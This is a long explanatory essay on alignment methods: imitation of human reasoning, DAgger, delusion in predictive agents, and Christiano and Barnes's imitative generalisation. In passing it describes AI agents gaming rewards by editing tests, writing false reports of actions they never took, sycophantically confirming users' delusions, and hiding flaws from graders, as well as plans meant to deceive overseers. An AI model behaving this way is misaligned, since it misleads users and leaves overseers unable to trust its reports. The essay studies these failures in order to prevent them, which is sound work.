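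More seriously, imitating a model teacher weakens the safety argument. If RL shaped the teacher's reasoning, it selected that reasoning for scoring well, and an imitator reasons only as much like a person as the teacher does. In the earlier example of the faulty program, a perfect imitator of the RL-trained agent would edit the test as often as that agent does, even though the imitator never received a score. Model-written text can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in it.

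### Whose reasoning, and who checks it

Aligned reasoning can't be checked against known correct answers, as mathematics can, so anyone collecting it has to decide who is trustworthy enough for an AI to imitate. Du and colleagues, who chose their volunteers for their skill at mathematics, did not have to decide this. Neither did MIRI, which judged its writers on how well they showed a dungeon master's thinking.

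Suppose two honest clerks receive the same suspicious invoice. One phones the supplier before paying. The other pays on time, because small suppliers depend on prompt payment, and tells the auditors. Either choice is defensible, and an imitator trained equally on both clerks will make each choice about half the time. If the developer wants one policy, someone has to reject one clerk's examples, and that person's values then count at least as much as the clerks'.

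Reviewers can also check only what people write down. A clerk who briefly considers approving a friend's invoice may well leave that out, and if she included it, a reviewer might delete it. The data would then show decent behaviour without showing how a decent person gets from a temptation to a refusal. Hu and Clune found a similar problem in an experiment that did not involve moral reasoning. Their early agents, trained throughout on the solver's perfect thoughts, often got stuck in testing and switched back and forth between wrong plans, because they had never practised recovering from a wrong thought. An agent trained on spotless moral reasoning might have the same gap.

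The amount of data also affects who can check it. The 50 solutions by QwQ total about 170,000 tokens, perhaps 130,000 words, and one patient person could check them all. Du and colleagues also mention a dataset of 3.2 million model-written solutions. A model has to do most of the checking at that size, and some researchers have had models write the ethical reasoning as well.

### Whether a written thought drives the action

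Imitating thoughts makes an agent safer only if the agent acts on them, which the loss that Hu and Clune used does not guarantee. The loss trains the agent to match the demonstrator's thoughts and actions, but the network that chooses the action receives the observations as well as the thought. When the observations are enough to predict the demonstrator's action, the network can ignore the thought without increasing the loss. Producing the thought before the action allows the thought to influence the action, unlike an explanation written afterwards, but does not ensure that it will.

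A developer can check by editing the thought, leaving everything else as it was, and measuring how much the action changes:

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid h, th) - \pi(a \mid h, th')\right|$$

Here h is the history, th the original thought and th′ the edited one. The result is 0 if the edit doesn't change the action and 1 if it changes the action completely. For example, suppose an agent that checks invoices has written that the amount is just below the limit for a second signature, so it is better to phone. The developer replaces this with a thought that the supplier has a long-standing contract, so it is fine to pay. If the agent phones anyway, it was acting on something other than what it wrote.

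Hu and Clune did something close to this. When they gave the trained agent the solver's thoughts in place of its own, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest tasks, so its actions did depend on the thoughts. The agent also nearly always announced an action, such as picking something up, in its thoughts before doing it, so they could stop it whenever it announced a forbidden one. In one test, the forbidden action was picking up the object the task asked for. Stopping the agent eliminated almost all the forbidden behaviour without retraining. But this agent had learned from thoughts that were nearly always the true reasons for the actions, and nothing in its training rewarded it for hiding a plan.

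Du and colleagues' results are less encouraging about language models' long chains of thought. They fine-tuned the base model on 50 QwQ solutions that ended in the wrong answer, and it scored 21.2%, slightly more than when trained on correct ones. They also had an ordinary model insert self-checks and reflections into existing solutions. Models trained on the edited solutions scored between 11.1% and 12.4%, against 11.5% with the originals, so reasoning can evidently look reflective without the reflection being useful.

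These experiments suggest that a model can learn to reason at length without learning much from the conclusions in its examples. If moral reasoning works similarly, a model might learn the form of a conscientious person's thinking and still reach different conclusions. The experiments do not establish that any particular line in a chain of thought has no effect on the answer, because they measured accuracy and the researchers did not edit the trained model's own thoughts. A developer who reads a decent thought followed by a decent action would have to test whether the thought led to the action.

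### Errors that compound

Even with good data, an agent has a difficulty that a classifier of photographs doesn't have, because its own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose that an imitator goes wrong with probability ε at each step in the situations that the demonstrator would reach, and that each wrong step costs 1. After its first error, it may be in a situation that the demonstrator never got into. The data offer no guidance there, and in the worst case every remaining step is wrong too. The first error comes at step t with probability at most ε and then costs at most T − t + 1, so

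$$\text{expected cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound T²ε is 100, which guarantees nothing because it allows every step to be wrong. If the chance of a first error is 1% at every step, the exact worst case is about 37 wrong steps on average. An imitator that always recovered immediately would average only Tε = 1 wrong step.

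Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), and it can bring the cost close to the lower figure. The idea is to get the demonstrator's advice in the situations that the learner actually reaches:

1. The demonstrator does the task, and the developer trains a first imitator on the record.
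2. The imitator does the task, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The demonstrator goes through these situations and labels each one with what she would have done.
4. The developer adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new imitator.
5. After several repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the developer keeps the imitator that did best in validation.

In the early rounds the demonstrator may take some of the actions in step 2 herself. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the mixture as

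$$\pi_t = \beta_t\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\,\hat\pi_t$$

where π* is the demonstrator, π̂ₜ is the current imitator and βₜ is the demonstrator's share. This share has to shrink so that its average over the rounds approaches zero, according to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). Otherwise the data would not come to reflect the situations that the imitator reaches by itself. The inventors of DAgger tested it on steering a car in a racing game, with a human player as the demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner. It did better than earlier methods in both.

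The guarantee depends on how well the demonstrator can recover from the learner's mistakes. Suppose that when the learner takes one wrong step and the demonstrator then takes over, the total loss is at most u higher than if she had acted throughout. The expected extra loss is then about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the learner reaches. If u is 1, this gives the figure of 1 from the example. If a mistake can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound is T²ε again. DAgger therefore helps least with mistakes that are hard to undo, such as sending money to a fraudster, and more with ones that are easy to correct, such as a clumsy email draft. The learner also makes mistakes during training, so developers would have to train it where those mistakes do no harm.

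If the agent writes out its reasoning, the demonstrator would read a transcript that has gone wrong and write the next thought and action. A clerk who sees that the agent has just approved a suspicious invoice might write, "I approved that too quickly. I should stop the payment before it goes out." Ordinary records of careful people contain few such recoveries. However, the demonstrator has to keep writing them for as long as the agent makes new kinds of mistakes.

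Hu and Clune fixed their stuck agents in a related way, by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training, from 100% of the solver's to none. When they made the switch all at once, the agent produced too many nonsensical thoughts. The gradual change gave the agent practice with its own mistakes in thinking, but it was not DAgger, because the solver still supplied the situations.

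### Agents that take their own actions as evidence

Two other failures persist even when a model predicts its training data as well as possible. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) explains the first with a trader who knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall. She buys or sells accordingly and always profits. Her records contain her trades and profits but not what she knew. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a profit after either action, because she never made a mistake. When the model trades by itself, it buys or sells at random, still predicts a profit, and is wrong half the time.

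This is called auto-suggestive delusion, and Ortega and colleagues described it in earlier work. The model treats its own purchase as evidence that somebody saw a reason to buy. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is in the text, the model continues as if it were an established fact.

Written reasoning can make this better or worse. If a clerk notes that she phoned the supplier and nobody there had heard of the invoice, the record contains the fact she acted on. But an agent that has learned to write such notes may write one without having phoned anybody, and then hold the invoice because of that false note. One precaution would be to take all reports of events from the agent's tools, such as a call log, and to train the agent never to write them itself.

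Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on games in which an expert opens a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, but the last five varied and only the expert knew them. When the network played, it had to guess the last five, yet it predicted that the lock would open. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. Its predictions became much more realistic, and their measure of delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no information about the last five positions.

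The second failure, predictor-policy incoherence, arises when a developer asks a predictor for the actions of someone who succeeds. In a card game with three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes later, and everything else loses. The best strategy is obviously to play diamonds. But suppose that the model has learned from people who play at random. They start with a diamond and win in one game out of eight, and start with a heart and win in one game out of four, so

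$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/4} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A model that plays as the winners did will start with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always play the other two diamonds if it started with a diamond. It chooses the first card as if a random player were going to choose the rest. A model that copies all the players, not only the winners, avoids this problem but plays no better than they do.

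Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on its own actions. In the card game, the model at first wins two-thirds of its games, and half of those wins start with a diamond. After one round of retraining on its wins, it starts with a diamond half the time. This rises to two-thirds after the second round and four-fifths after the third, so the odds double each round. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on an optimal policy if the original model gives every action some probability. They also tried it on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model that moved first from 0.71 to 0.83.

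This remedy is a poor fit for a developer who wants to keep an agent human-like. Each round multiplies an action's probability by how often it leads to success, much like the crude RL in the faulty-program example, so editing the test would become more common here too if it counted as success. The remedy for delusion is less risky because it only requires accurate records of what happened after the agent acted, without selecting for successes. A developer could correct the delusion without correcting the incoherence. Douglas and colleagues suggest that people might want to keep both limitations to restrict what powerful agents can do. Their experiments used small networks and simple games, so it is unclear how much either failure affects large language models.

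### Asking the demonstrator when unsure

With DAgger, the learner makes mistakes and gets advice afterwards. The online imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed asks beforehand, and it has no separate training phase. It starts with many candidate accounts of how the demonstrator behaves and gives more weight to those that have predicted her well. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the still-plausible accounts gives, and acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability it asks her to act:

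$$q = 1 - \sum_a \min_k \pi_k(a \mid h)$$

where q is the probability of asking and πₖ is the k-th plausible account. Suppose that one account has the clerk phoning the supplier 90% of the time and paying 10% of the time, and that another has 60% and 40%. The imitator phones with probability 60%, pays with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. If even one plausible account rules an action out, the imitator never takes that action by itself.

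If the true account is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely to take an action unaided than the demonstrator would be. Including the times she steps in, the total probability of the action is at most 1 + q times her own. In the example, if the first account is true, the imitator pays the invoice in 10% of cases and the clerk pays it in another 3%, compared with 10% if she had been in charge throughout. The 1 + q factors multiply from step to step, so the guarantee becomes weak unless requests become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking tends to zero.

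The proof holds for almost any environment and for a demonstrator who acts partly at random. Its demanding assumption is that the true account of the demonstrator is on the list from the start. The imitator also has to keep a wide enough range of plausible accounts that it does not discard the true one through bad luck, and the demonstrator has to be available whenever the imitator asks.

No one can list every possible explanation of a real person's behaviour. A practical substitute might be to train several networks on the same records and ask a person whenever the networks disagree. That would catch many unfamiliar situations, but networks with the same training data can make the same mistake. If they had all learned to detect fraud by an invoice's typeface, they would agree on a foreign invoice and no one would be asked about it.

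### Narrowing a mixture of people

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on 9,875 hours of people playing the video game *Bleeding Edge*. Players start each match by running to one of three jump pads, which takes about ten seconds. The agent reached a pad in 56% of its attempts. Like human players, it used all three pads and favoured the middle one. The researchers attributed many of its failures to distribution shift. For example, the recordings covered thirteen characters, but the test used only one.

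Fine-tuning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, raised the success rate to 89%. A network trained only on those 300 runs failed about twice as often as the pre-trained one, which could often correct itself after drifting off course. A large, messy record of human behaviour apparently contains many recoveries, so it is a low-effort partial substitute for the demonstrator's work in DAgger.

The agent still went to all three pads, but the researchers wanted it to choose one. More imitation of the same mixture could not achieve that. They ranked the agent's runs automatically, trained a model to predict the ranking, and used its predictions as the reward for RL. The agent learned to go to the left pad reliably, but this took most of a training run that lasted about a day. After the same amount of training for the right pad, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time. Only 1% of the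 fine-tuned agent's runs that ended at the right pad had begun on the right-hand side, so RL had almost no successes from that side to reinforce. The researchers solved this by first fine-tuning the agent on the 20% of its runs that the reward model rated highest, which also made training for the left pad more efficient.

A model trained on human reasoning would learn a mixture of all the characters in the data, but the developer would want one decent character. One way to get there is to filter the agent's runs and train it to imitate the best of them, which has the advantage that each round is ordinary imitation learning. Filtering for decent reasoning is harder than filtering by which jump pad an agent has reached, which a program can easily check, because it requires a person or a model that can recognise decent reasoning. Over many rounds, any reasoning that merely looked decent to that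 judge would spread as well.

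## Imitative generalisation step by step

The methods for training on human reasoning all need a person who can do the task, or at least recognise when someone has done it well. Christiano designed imitative generalisation for questions where nobody can do either. He proposed it in 2020 as "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes, who worked with him at OpenAI, set out a simplified version in 2021. It is a research proposal, and Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan that year that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work in practice, though she thought the direction was right.

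### Questions that people cannot answer

Suppose a model has learned from millions of medical records that a common combination of drugs slowly damages the kidneys, and no doctor has noticed. Developers want the model to report such findings, but they can only train it on questions whose answers they can check. A model that reports what it has learned and a model that reports what a doctor would say get the same score on all of those questions. The second model would answer that this combination of drugs is safe.

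Christiano worries that training may favour the second model. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, this is because that model's policy deals only with information that people can verify, so it may be much simpler. Barnes told Filan that every mistake in the training data also favours the wrong kind of model. An honest model of the world fails to predict the mistaken labels, while a model that reasons about how people produced the labels predicts them correctly.

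More generally, when several patterns fit the training data equally well, a network's design and training make it more likely to learn some than others. Christiano treats this tendency as the network's prior, meaning the plausibility assigned to each explanation before any data come in. A network's prior can be very different from a person's, as with the fraud detector that relied on a typeface. Christiano wants to use the human prior instead.

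### Searching for guidance

Christiano builds up to the scheme from simpler cases. Suppose a government has a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, and wants answers to new questions about the next few years. If the record is short, a person can read all of it and use what she learns to answer the questions. If there are too many questions for her to answer, she can answer a random sample, and a model can learn to imitate her on the rest. But if the record contains a billion examples, she can't read it all, and her answers will miss most of what she could have learned from it.

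She could still use a summary of the lessons in it. For forecasting, this might consist of a few ways of extending trends, some background assumptions and a list of estimates. Nobody can write the summary by hand without reading the record, so a computer has to search for one. This summary is the guidance z, and the search looks for the version with the highest score:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big]$$

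Here x₁ to x_N are the questions in the record and y₁ to y_N are the known answers. P_H(z) is the human prior, or how plausible people find the guidance before seeing how well it fits. P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability a person would give the known answer if she took the guidance as true. The first term penalises guidance that people find far-fetched, and the second penalises guidance that leads them to wrong answers. Nobody has to read the whole record, because each judgement concerns either the guidance alone or the guidance and one example.

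People then use the best guidance, z*, to answer new questions. For each new question x′, they supply the probabilities P_H(y′ | x′, z*), and a model learns to imitate them.

Even so, the search would need far more judgements than people have time to make, so Barnes has models predict most of them:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for z are. They also judge how likely the known answers are if a given candidate is true.
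2. One model learns to predict the judgements of plausibility, and a second learns to predict the judgements of fit.
3. A search uses the two models to look for the z with the highest total score.
4. As the search moves on to new candidates, people judge some of those too, and the developer retrains both models on the new judgements.
5. When the search has settled on z*, people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions. A third model learns to predict their answers and then answers the rest.

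People find it hard to state the probability of a long document, so Barnes would have them compare two candidates at a time. This can be enough because the search needs only differences in score. But the comparisons have to show how much more plausible one candidate is, because the search weighs that against the difference in fit.

### The husky on grass

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photos of dogs. The workers who label the photos are familiar with dogs but do not know the breeds, and no guidebook exists. They have one set of photos with labels and another without. All the huskies in the labelled set happen to be on snow, but some in the unlabelled set are on grass.

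Two pieces of guidance explain the labelled photos equally well. One describes a husky as a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. The other says that a photo shows a husky if the lower half is mostly white. With invented numbers, and natural logarithms throughout, the scores might be:

| Guidance | Log prior | Fit to the labelled photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like, fluffy dog | −10 | −5 | −15 |
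| White pixels below | −18 | −5 | −23 |

Both guidances fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior. The first scores 8 higher, which makes it about 3,000 times as probable as the second. The workers can judge this without having seen a husky, because they know that a breed name normally refers to the dog and not to the ground under it.

A worker then sees an unlabelled photo of a husky on grass. With the winning guidance, she might put the probability of "husky" at 90%. With the other guidance, she might say 2%, because the lower half of the photo has hardly any white. The final model learns from the 90% estimate. A network trained directly on the labelled photos could have learned either rule.

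The labelled data can also outweigh the human prior. Suppose that the labelled set includes another 20 photos, all of malamutes standing on grass, with the label "not a husky". Malamutes also look rather like wolves, so a worker with the first guidance gives the correct label a probability of only 50% each time. Suppose also that every husky in the set has pale blue eyes and no malamute does. A third piece of guidance mentions the eyes. The workers find such eyes odd for a dog, so they give this guidance a log prior of −14. With either this guidance or the rule about white pixels, they give the correct label a probability of 90% each time.

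| Guidance | Log prior | Fit to the earlier photos | Fit to the 20 malamutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-like, fluffy dog | −10 | −5 | −13.9 | −28.9 |
| White pixels below | −18 | −5 | −2.1 | −25.1 |
| Wolf-like, fluffy dog with pale blue eyes | −14 | −5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |

The guidance about eyes now wins, although people found it less plausible than the plain description. This is how the scheme is supposed to teach people something they did not know. The guidance would have overtaken the plain description after seven malamutes. After fourteen, the rule about white pixels also overtakes the plain description, so a search that never found the guidance about eyes would choose the white-pixel rule. The human prior therefore protects against a bad rule only if the search finds a good one that fits about as well.

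Barnes acknowledges that dogs are an easy case, because people could write a guidebook or study the labelled photos themselves. The scheme is for patterns too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### What the networks do and do not have to generalise

Imitative generalisation still uses neural networks, which have whatever priors their design gives them. But each network is used only on the kind of case it was trained on.

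| Model | What it learns from people | What it then predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility model | Ratings of the guidance that the search is currently considering | Ratings of similar guidance |
| Fit model | How likely known answers are, given that guidance | The same for the other labelled examples |
| Final answerer | Answers to a random sample of new questions, given z* | Answers to the other new questions |

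This is why step 4 retrains the plausibility model repeatedly. A model trained only on short, sensible descriptions of dogs might give a high rating to a bizarre text that the search finds later. Retraining adds human ratings of such texts, so the model does not have to extrapolate from the sensible ones.

In the last row, people generalise from snow to grass by applying the guidance. The final answerer has already trained on huskies on grass, labelled by people with z*. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes the network as only interpolating between human predictions. Its developers can also check its answers against those of people with z*, which was impossible before. If these people disagree with ten of 500 answers picked at random, the rate of disagreement on the rest is probably around 2%.

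This check only measures how well the model imitates people, so it won't reveal an error in z* about huskies that makes both the people and the model wrong. A random sample can also miss very rare failures. The scheme also depends on networks that can imitate human judgement well when they have plenty of examples. If they can't, their own priors will partly determine the answers.

In imitative generalisation, the guidance scores well only if people who rely on it give the right answers. A simpler method would train a model to predict the answers and explain its reasoning, and would penalise explanations that sound suspicious. But that training wouldn't require the explanation to match how the model makes its predictions. The model could identify huskies by the snow and write about their ears, much as an agent can act on something other than its written thoughts.

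The fit model must predict what a person would say, not the right answer. A model trained on the correct labels could learn to recognise huskies by itself, so the search could score well without putting anything useful into the guidance z. The person being imitated knows nothing about breeds except what she reads in the guidance, so facts about breeds can improve the score only if the guidance contains them.

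### The link to Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule says how an ideal reasoner would revise her beliefs after reading the whole record D. For any piece of guidance z,

$$P(z \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid z)\,P(z)}{P(D)}$$

If the answers are independent of one another once z is given, P(D | z) is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(z \mid D) = \log P(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i, z) - \log P(D)$$

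The last term is the same for every z, so it doesn't affect which z scores highest. Replacing P with human judgements in the remaining terms gives the score used in the search. The highest-scoring z, z*, is therefore the guidance that a person would find most probable if she could update on all the data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives this derivation, and statisticians call the result a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

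A MAP estimate keeps only the most probable hypothesis, even when another is almost as probable. If the labelled set had contained seven malamutes instead of twenty, the guidance about blue eyes would have had a probability of 52%, the plain description 47% and the rule about white pixels 1%. A MAP search would still have returned only the guidance about blue eyes, whereas a careful person would want to know that both descriptions of the dog were plausible.

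Barnes told Filan that Christiano meant z to describe a spread of possibilities, not a point estimate of this kind. For example, z could be a statement that each person with a disease infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. *Notes on Learning the Prior* still uses the MAP reading, on the grounds that it is hard to see what else the concrete descriptions of the scheme could produce.

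The mathematics does allow for the fuller version. Let q be a probability distribution over explanations h, and suppose that z describes q rather than any single explanation. Let p be the human prior over explanations. The search then maximises

$$F(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}\big[\log P(y_i \mid x_i, h)\big] - D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the average fit, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Substituting Bayes' rule for each h gives

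$$F(q) = \log P(D) - D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, P(h \mid D)\big)$$

F is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when q equals the beliefs given by Bayes' rule (52%, 47% and 1% in the example).

Barnes likewise claims that replacing the prior score with a KL divergence reproduces a correct Bayesian update. This holds with two corrections. First, the divergence should be subtracted. Her formula adds it, which would reward guidance for departing from the prior, so the plus sign must be a slip. Second, the logarithm has to be taken for each explanation before the fit is averaged over them. A person who reads z and gives one overall probability for each photo is averaging before the logarithm, so the match is only approximate.

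### Guidance as text

The simplest form for z is a document, because people can read it, argue about it and delete sentences they do not believe. Searching for a good document is harder than training a network, because text cannot be adjusted in small, continuous steps towards a better score. Christiano and Barnes suggest having people propose or edit guidance, then training a model to imitate them and using it to guide the search.

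Language models can now do something like this search themselves. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and improved only its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt to increase the reward, so whatever the system learned was written in the prompt.

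The researchers tried this in three settings with deliberately exploitable rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. The second rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users but not with those of sceptical ones. In the third, the model built chains of words and criticised its own work, and it could get a better grade by not mentioning the flaws.

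When a prompt led the model to exploit the reward often, the prompt usually described the exploit in plain English. For example, one prompt instructed the model to look up whether a user tended to follow advice blindly and, if so, to confirm the user's suspicions. Models that learned to exploit the reward through RL mentioned the exploit less consistently in their chains of thought. The researchers then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions from the prompts, which generally reduced the exploitation and improved performance on the real task.

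A commenter on the work saw big similarities to imitative generalisation, but knew of no experiments on imitative generalisation itself. The work's experiments support the idea that a search can put useful lessons into text that people can inspect, but in two of the three settings no prompt achieved as much reward as RL did.

But they leave out the human half of the scheme. No one rated the prompts for plausibility during the search, and a language model with its own habits read each prompt. If that model already exploited the reward without being instructed to, the prompt did not necessarily mention the exploit. A person who knows only what z contains about the task, or a faithful imitation of that person, would have less of this problem. Deleting bad instructions is also a different test from applying the human prior, which is about whether the guidance is likely to be true.

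### Guidance as an annotated network

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. For such cases, Barnes suggests that z could be a neural network with notes describing what its parts do. One note might read that one neuron responds to dogs' ears, and another that the final neuron signals a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and it can start from a network already trained on the labelled photos.

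Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photos. With only written guidance, the labeller would have to go through each image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. With an annotated network, the labeller could run the photo through it and find that the detectors for a fluffy coat and pointed ears are active and the one for floppy ears is not. The labeller does not need to know how the ear detector works, so the written guidance can be much shorter.

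The notes might be false, and the two parts of the score catch different errors. If a note describes a boat detector as an ear detector, people who rely on it will label dogs badly, and the fit will be worse. If a note describes a part that responds to snow as a husky detector, the fit will still be perfect, because huskies and snow always appear together in the labelled photos. Only the prior can catch this second error. A person who looked at the connections would see that the supposed husky detector takes its input from a snow detector and nothing from the ears, coat or tail, and would judge the whole arrangement implausible.

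The prior also has to heavily penalise guidance that just tells people to copy the output of some large network. Barnes pointed out to Filan that such guidance would fit the training data very well and bring back the original problem.

Imitative generalisation closely resembles Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In Microscope AI, developers train a network, study what it has learned and let people use that knowledge, without ever deploying the network itself. Imitative generalisation instead searches from the start for something that people can understand. It also tests whether an interpretation is correct by checking whether people who rely on it get the right answers on the training data.

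Geoffrey Irving, who first proposed having AI systems debate each other, thinks that z will probably end up being the weights of a network. If so, *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation may become a version of Microscope AI.

### Guidance too long to read

Guidance that contains everything a large network has learned could easily be too long for a person to read, perhaps as long as a library. Christiano's full proposal therefore includes help for people in using the guidance, which Barnes's simplified version leaves out. There are two main candidates for this help.

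In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones and passes them to AI assistants. The first assistant is a model trained to imitate her on small tasks. A second model then learns to imitate her working with the first, and so on, so each new model can handle larger questions. To apply this to z, the person might ask one assistant to look up coats in the library and another to look up ears, then combine their reports.

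In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person judges who won. Assuming that everything in the library is true, they might dispute whether a photo shows a husky. Each would quote the few sentences that help its case, and the judge would read only those. The debaters could also argue about the prior, with one pointing to a passage that makes the guidance as a whole less believable.

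Debate also benefits from z. Barnes described to Filan two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by tracking energy or by adding up forces. Each claims that its approach has worked better on past problems, but neither can give an argument for this. The judge could settle it only by going through all the past problems, and would have to do so again the next time a similar dispute arose. With imitative generalisation, the search has already done that work, and the debaters can look up in z when each approach succeeds.

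Without z, an overseer given such a claim has to reread the data, refuse to rely on the answer, or trust it without checking it. The first two make the system less useful, and the third makes it less safe.

The human prior is harder to apply to a library than to a sentence about dogs, because the whole library has to be judged at once, even though answering one question may take only a few pages of it.

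### Judging an agent's plan

So far z has helped people label things, but for an agent the most important questions are about what its plans would do. Suppose an agent runs purchasing for a hospital and proposes to buy all the surgical gloves from one supplier, which would save 8%. The overseer, who has to approve the plan, sees nothing wrong with it. But the agent has learned from the purchasing records of thousands of hospitals, which she could never read. Those records show that hospitals with a single supplier run out of gloves far more often.

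A search over those records could put this lesson into z*. The overseer then estimates the chance that the plan will cause a shortage within three years. She might have said 5% by herself, but with the guidance she says 30% and sends the plan back. A final answerer trained on her answers to many such questions could then examine every purchase the agent proposes, and she could check a random few.

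The same approach could expose a deliberately bad plan. In Barnes's account, one copy of a model proposes a plan and another, the critic, looks for consequences the overseer would object to, such as the model gaining a lot of power. The overseer rejects the plan if the critic can back up its claim. Often the only evidence for the claim is a pattern in a large amount of data, and z gives the critic something to cite that the overseer has reason to believe.

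Barnes thinks that people could catch a model deceiving them if they could find out everything it knows, though she is less sure that they need to find out all of it. This kind of oversight does not prevent mistakes that come from the model's ignorance. An agent that does not know about cliffs may still walk off one, and its overseer will learn nothing about cliffs from the same data.

The developer would also have to use the overseer's verdicts only to veto plans. If her approval became the reward for further training, the agent could learn to propose harmful plans that z* gives her no reason to question.

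## Why imitative generalisation is hard to carry out

A developer trying to implement imitative generalisation would have trouble deciding what form z should take, even before starting any search.

### Putting a network's knowledge into words

The guidance has to capture everything a network could learn from the data, and people still have to understand it. This is hard even for identifying dog breeds, because workers who check photos against a list of features may do worse than people who recognise the breed by sight. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, suggests adding diagrams. But people are unusually good at vision, and she finds it much less clear how to help them follow instructions about how proteins fold.

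A rough calculation with invented figures gives an idea of how long the text might be. Suppose a network has 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, and training has stored two bits of useful information in each. English carries roughly one bit per character, so writing the information out would take about 200 million characters, or more than 300 books of 100,000 words.

An annotated network avoids most of this writing. The OpenAI Microscope, a step in this direction, has several kinds of visualisation for every significant neuron and layer in a set of image networks. Barnes reports that the team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. That is encouraging, but people can see the differences between dogs once they know where to look. Barnes does not know what annotations would let a person access everything a network has learned, or understand its computation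 well enough to judge how plausible it is.

Guidance that people can understand may also take too much computation to find. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation than training one that only predicts the shape. ARC hoped that imitative generalisation could narrow this gap, because it searches for good guidance directly instead of waiting for people and their AI assistants to discover it through normal science. But the guidance must still be in a form that people can use, and ARC allows that finding it could take more computation than building the same knowledge into an agent.

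The experiments with optimised prompts by Biddulph and colleagues partly test this step, because their search could change only words. Where no prompt matched RL's reward, perhaps some of what RL taught the model was hard to put into a prompt, or the search over prompts was weaker than RL.

### Judging a very long document

Once a developer has settled on a format for z, people have to judge how plausible a given z is. In a comment on Barnes's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that they could. People are bad at assigning prior probabilities even to fairly simple statements, which he considers the main reason we need science. Yet the human prior seemed to him the only thing that would stop the search from filling z with specific claims about the world.

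Barnes agreed that people are not necessarily good at this, but replied that nobody has a better prior than the best judgement of a person with AI help. If that person thought a network's prior was better than her own, she could adopt it. On Barnes's account, scientists collect data and measure how well theories fit. They still rely on a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit any set of data, and they prefer simple and elegant ones.

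This defends the human prior well if people can tell when to defer to the network. It gives less reason to think the prior is accurate enough for cases like the husky on grass, where the labelled data do not favour either rule and any mistake in the prior directly affects the answers.

Ngo also had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to many big claims taken together, since they can interact in arbitrarily complicated ways. Take a thousand statements that are each 99% likely. If they are independent, the probability that they are all true is

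$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

and the natural logarithm of this is about −10. If the statements are instead all true or all false together, the probability is 0.99 and the logarithm is about −0.01. Someone who rates every statement correctly can therefore be wrong by 10 in the log prior because she has misjudged how the statements depend on one another. In the earlier example, a difference of only 8 separated the sensible description of a husky from the rule about white pixels.

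Barnes answered that people would have AI help and would only need to assess whether a change makes z more or less plausible, though she was not sure how much of a roadblock this left. Comparisons do remove a lot of the work. If the search replaces a sentence s with s′ and leaves the rest of the guidance, r, alone, then

$$\log P(r, s') - \log P(r, s) = \log P(s' \mid r) - \log P(s \mid r)$$

so nobody has to judge how plausible r is. But both terms on the right still depend on r, which is the rest of the library. A new sentence that is sensible by itself may contradict something 200 books away.

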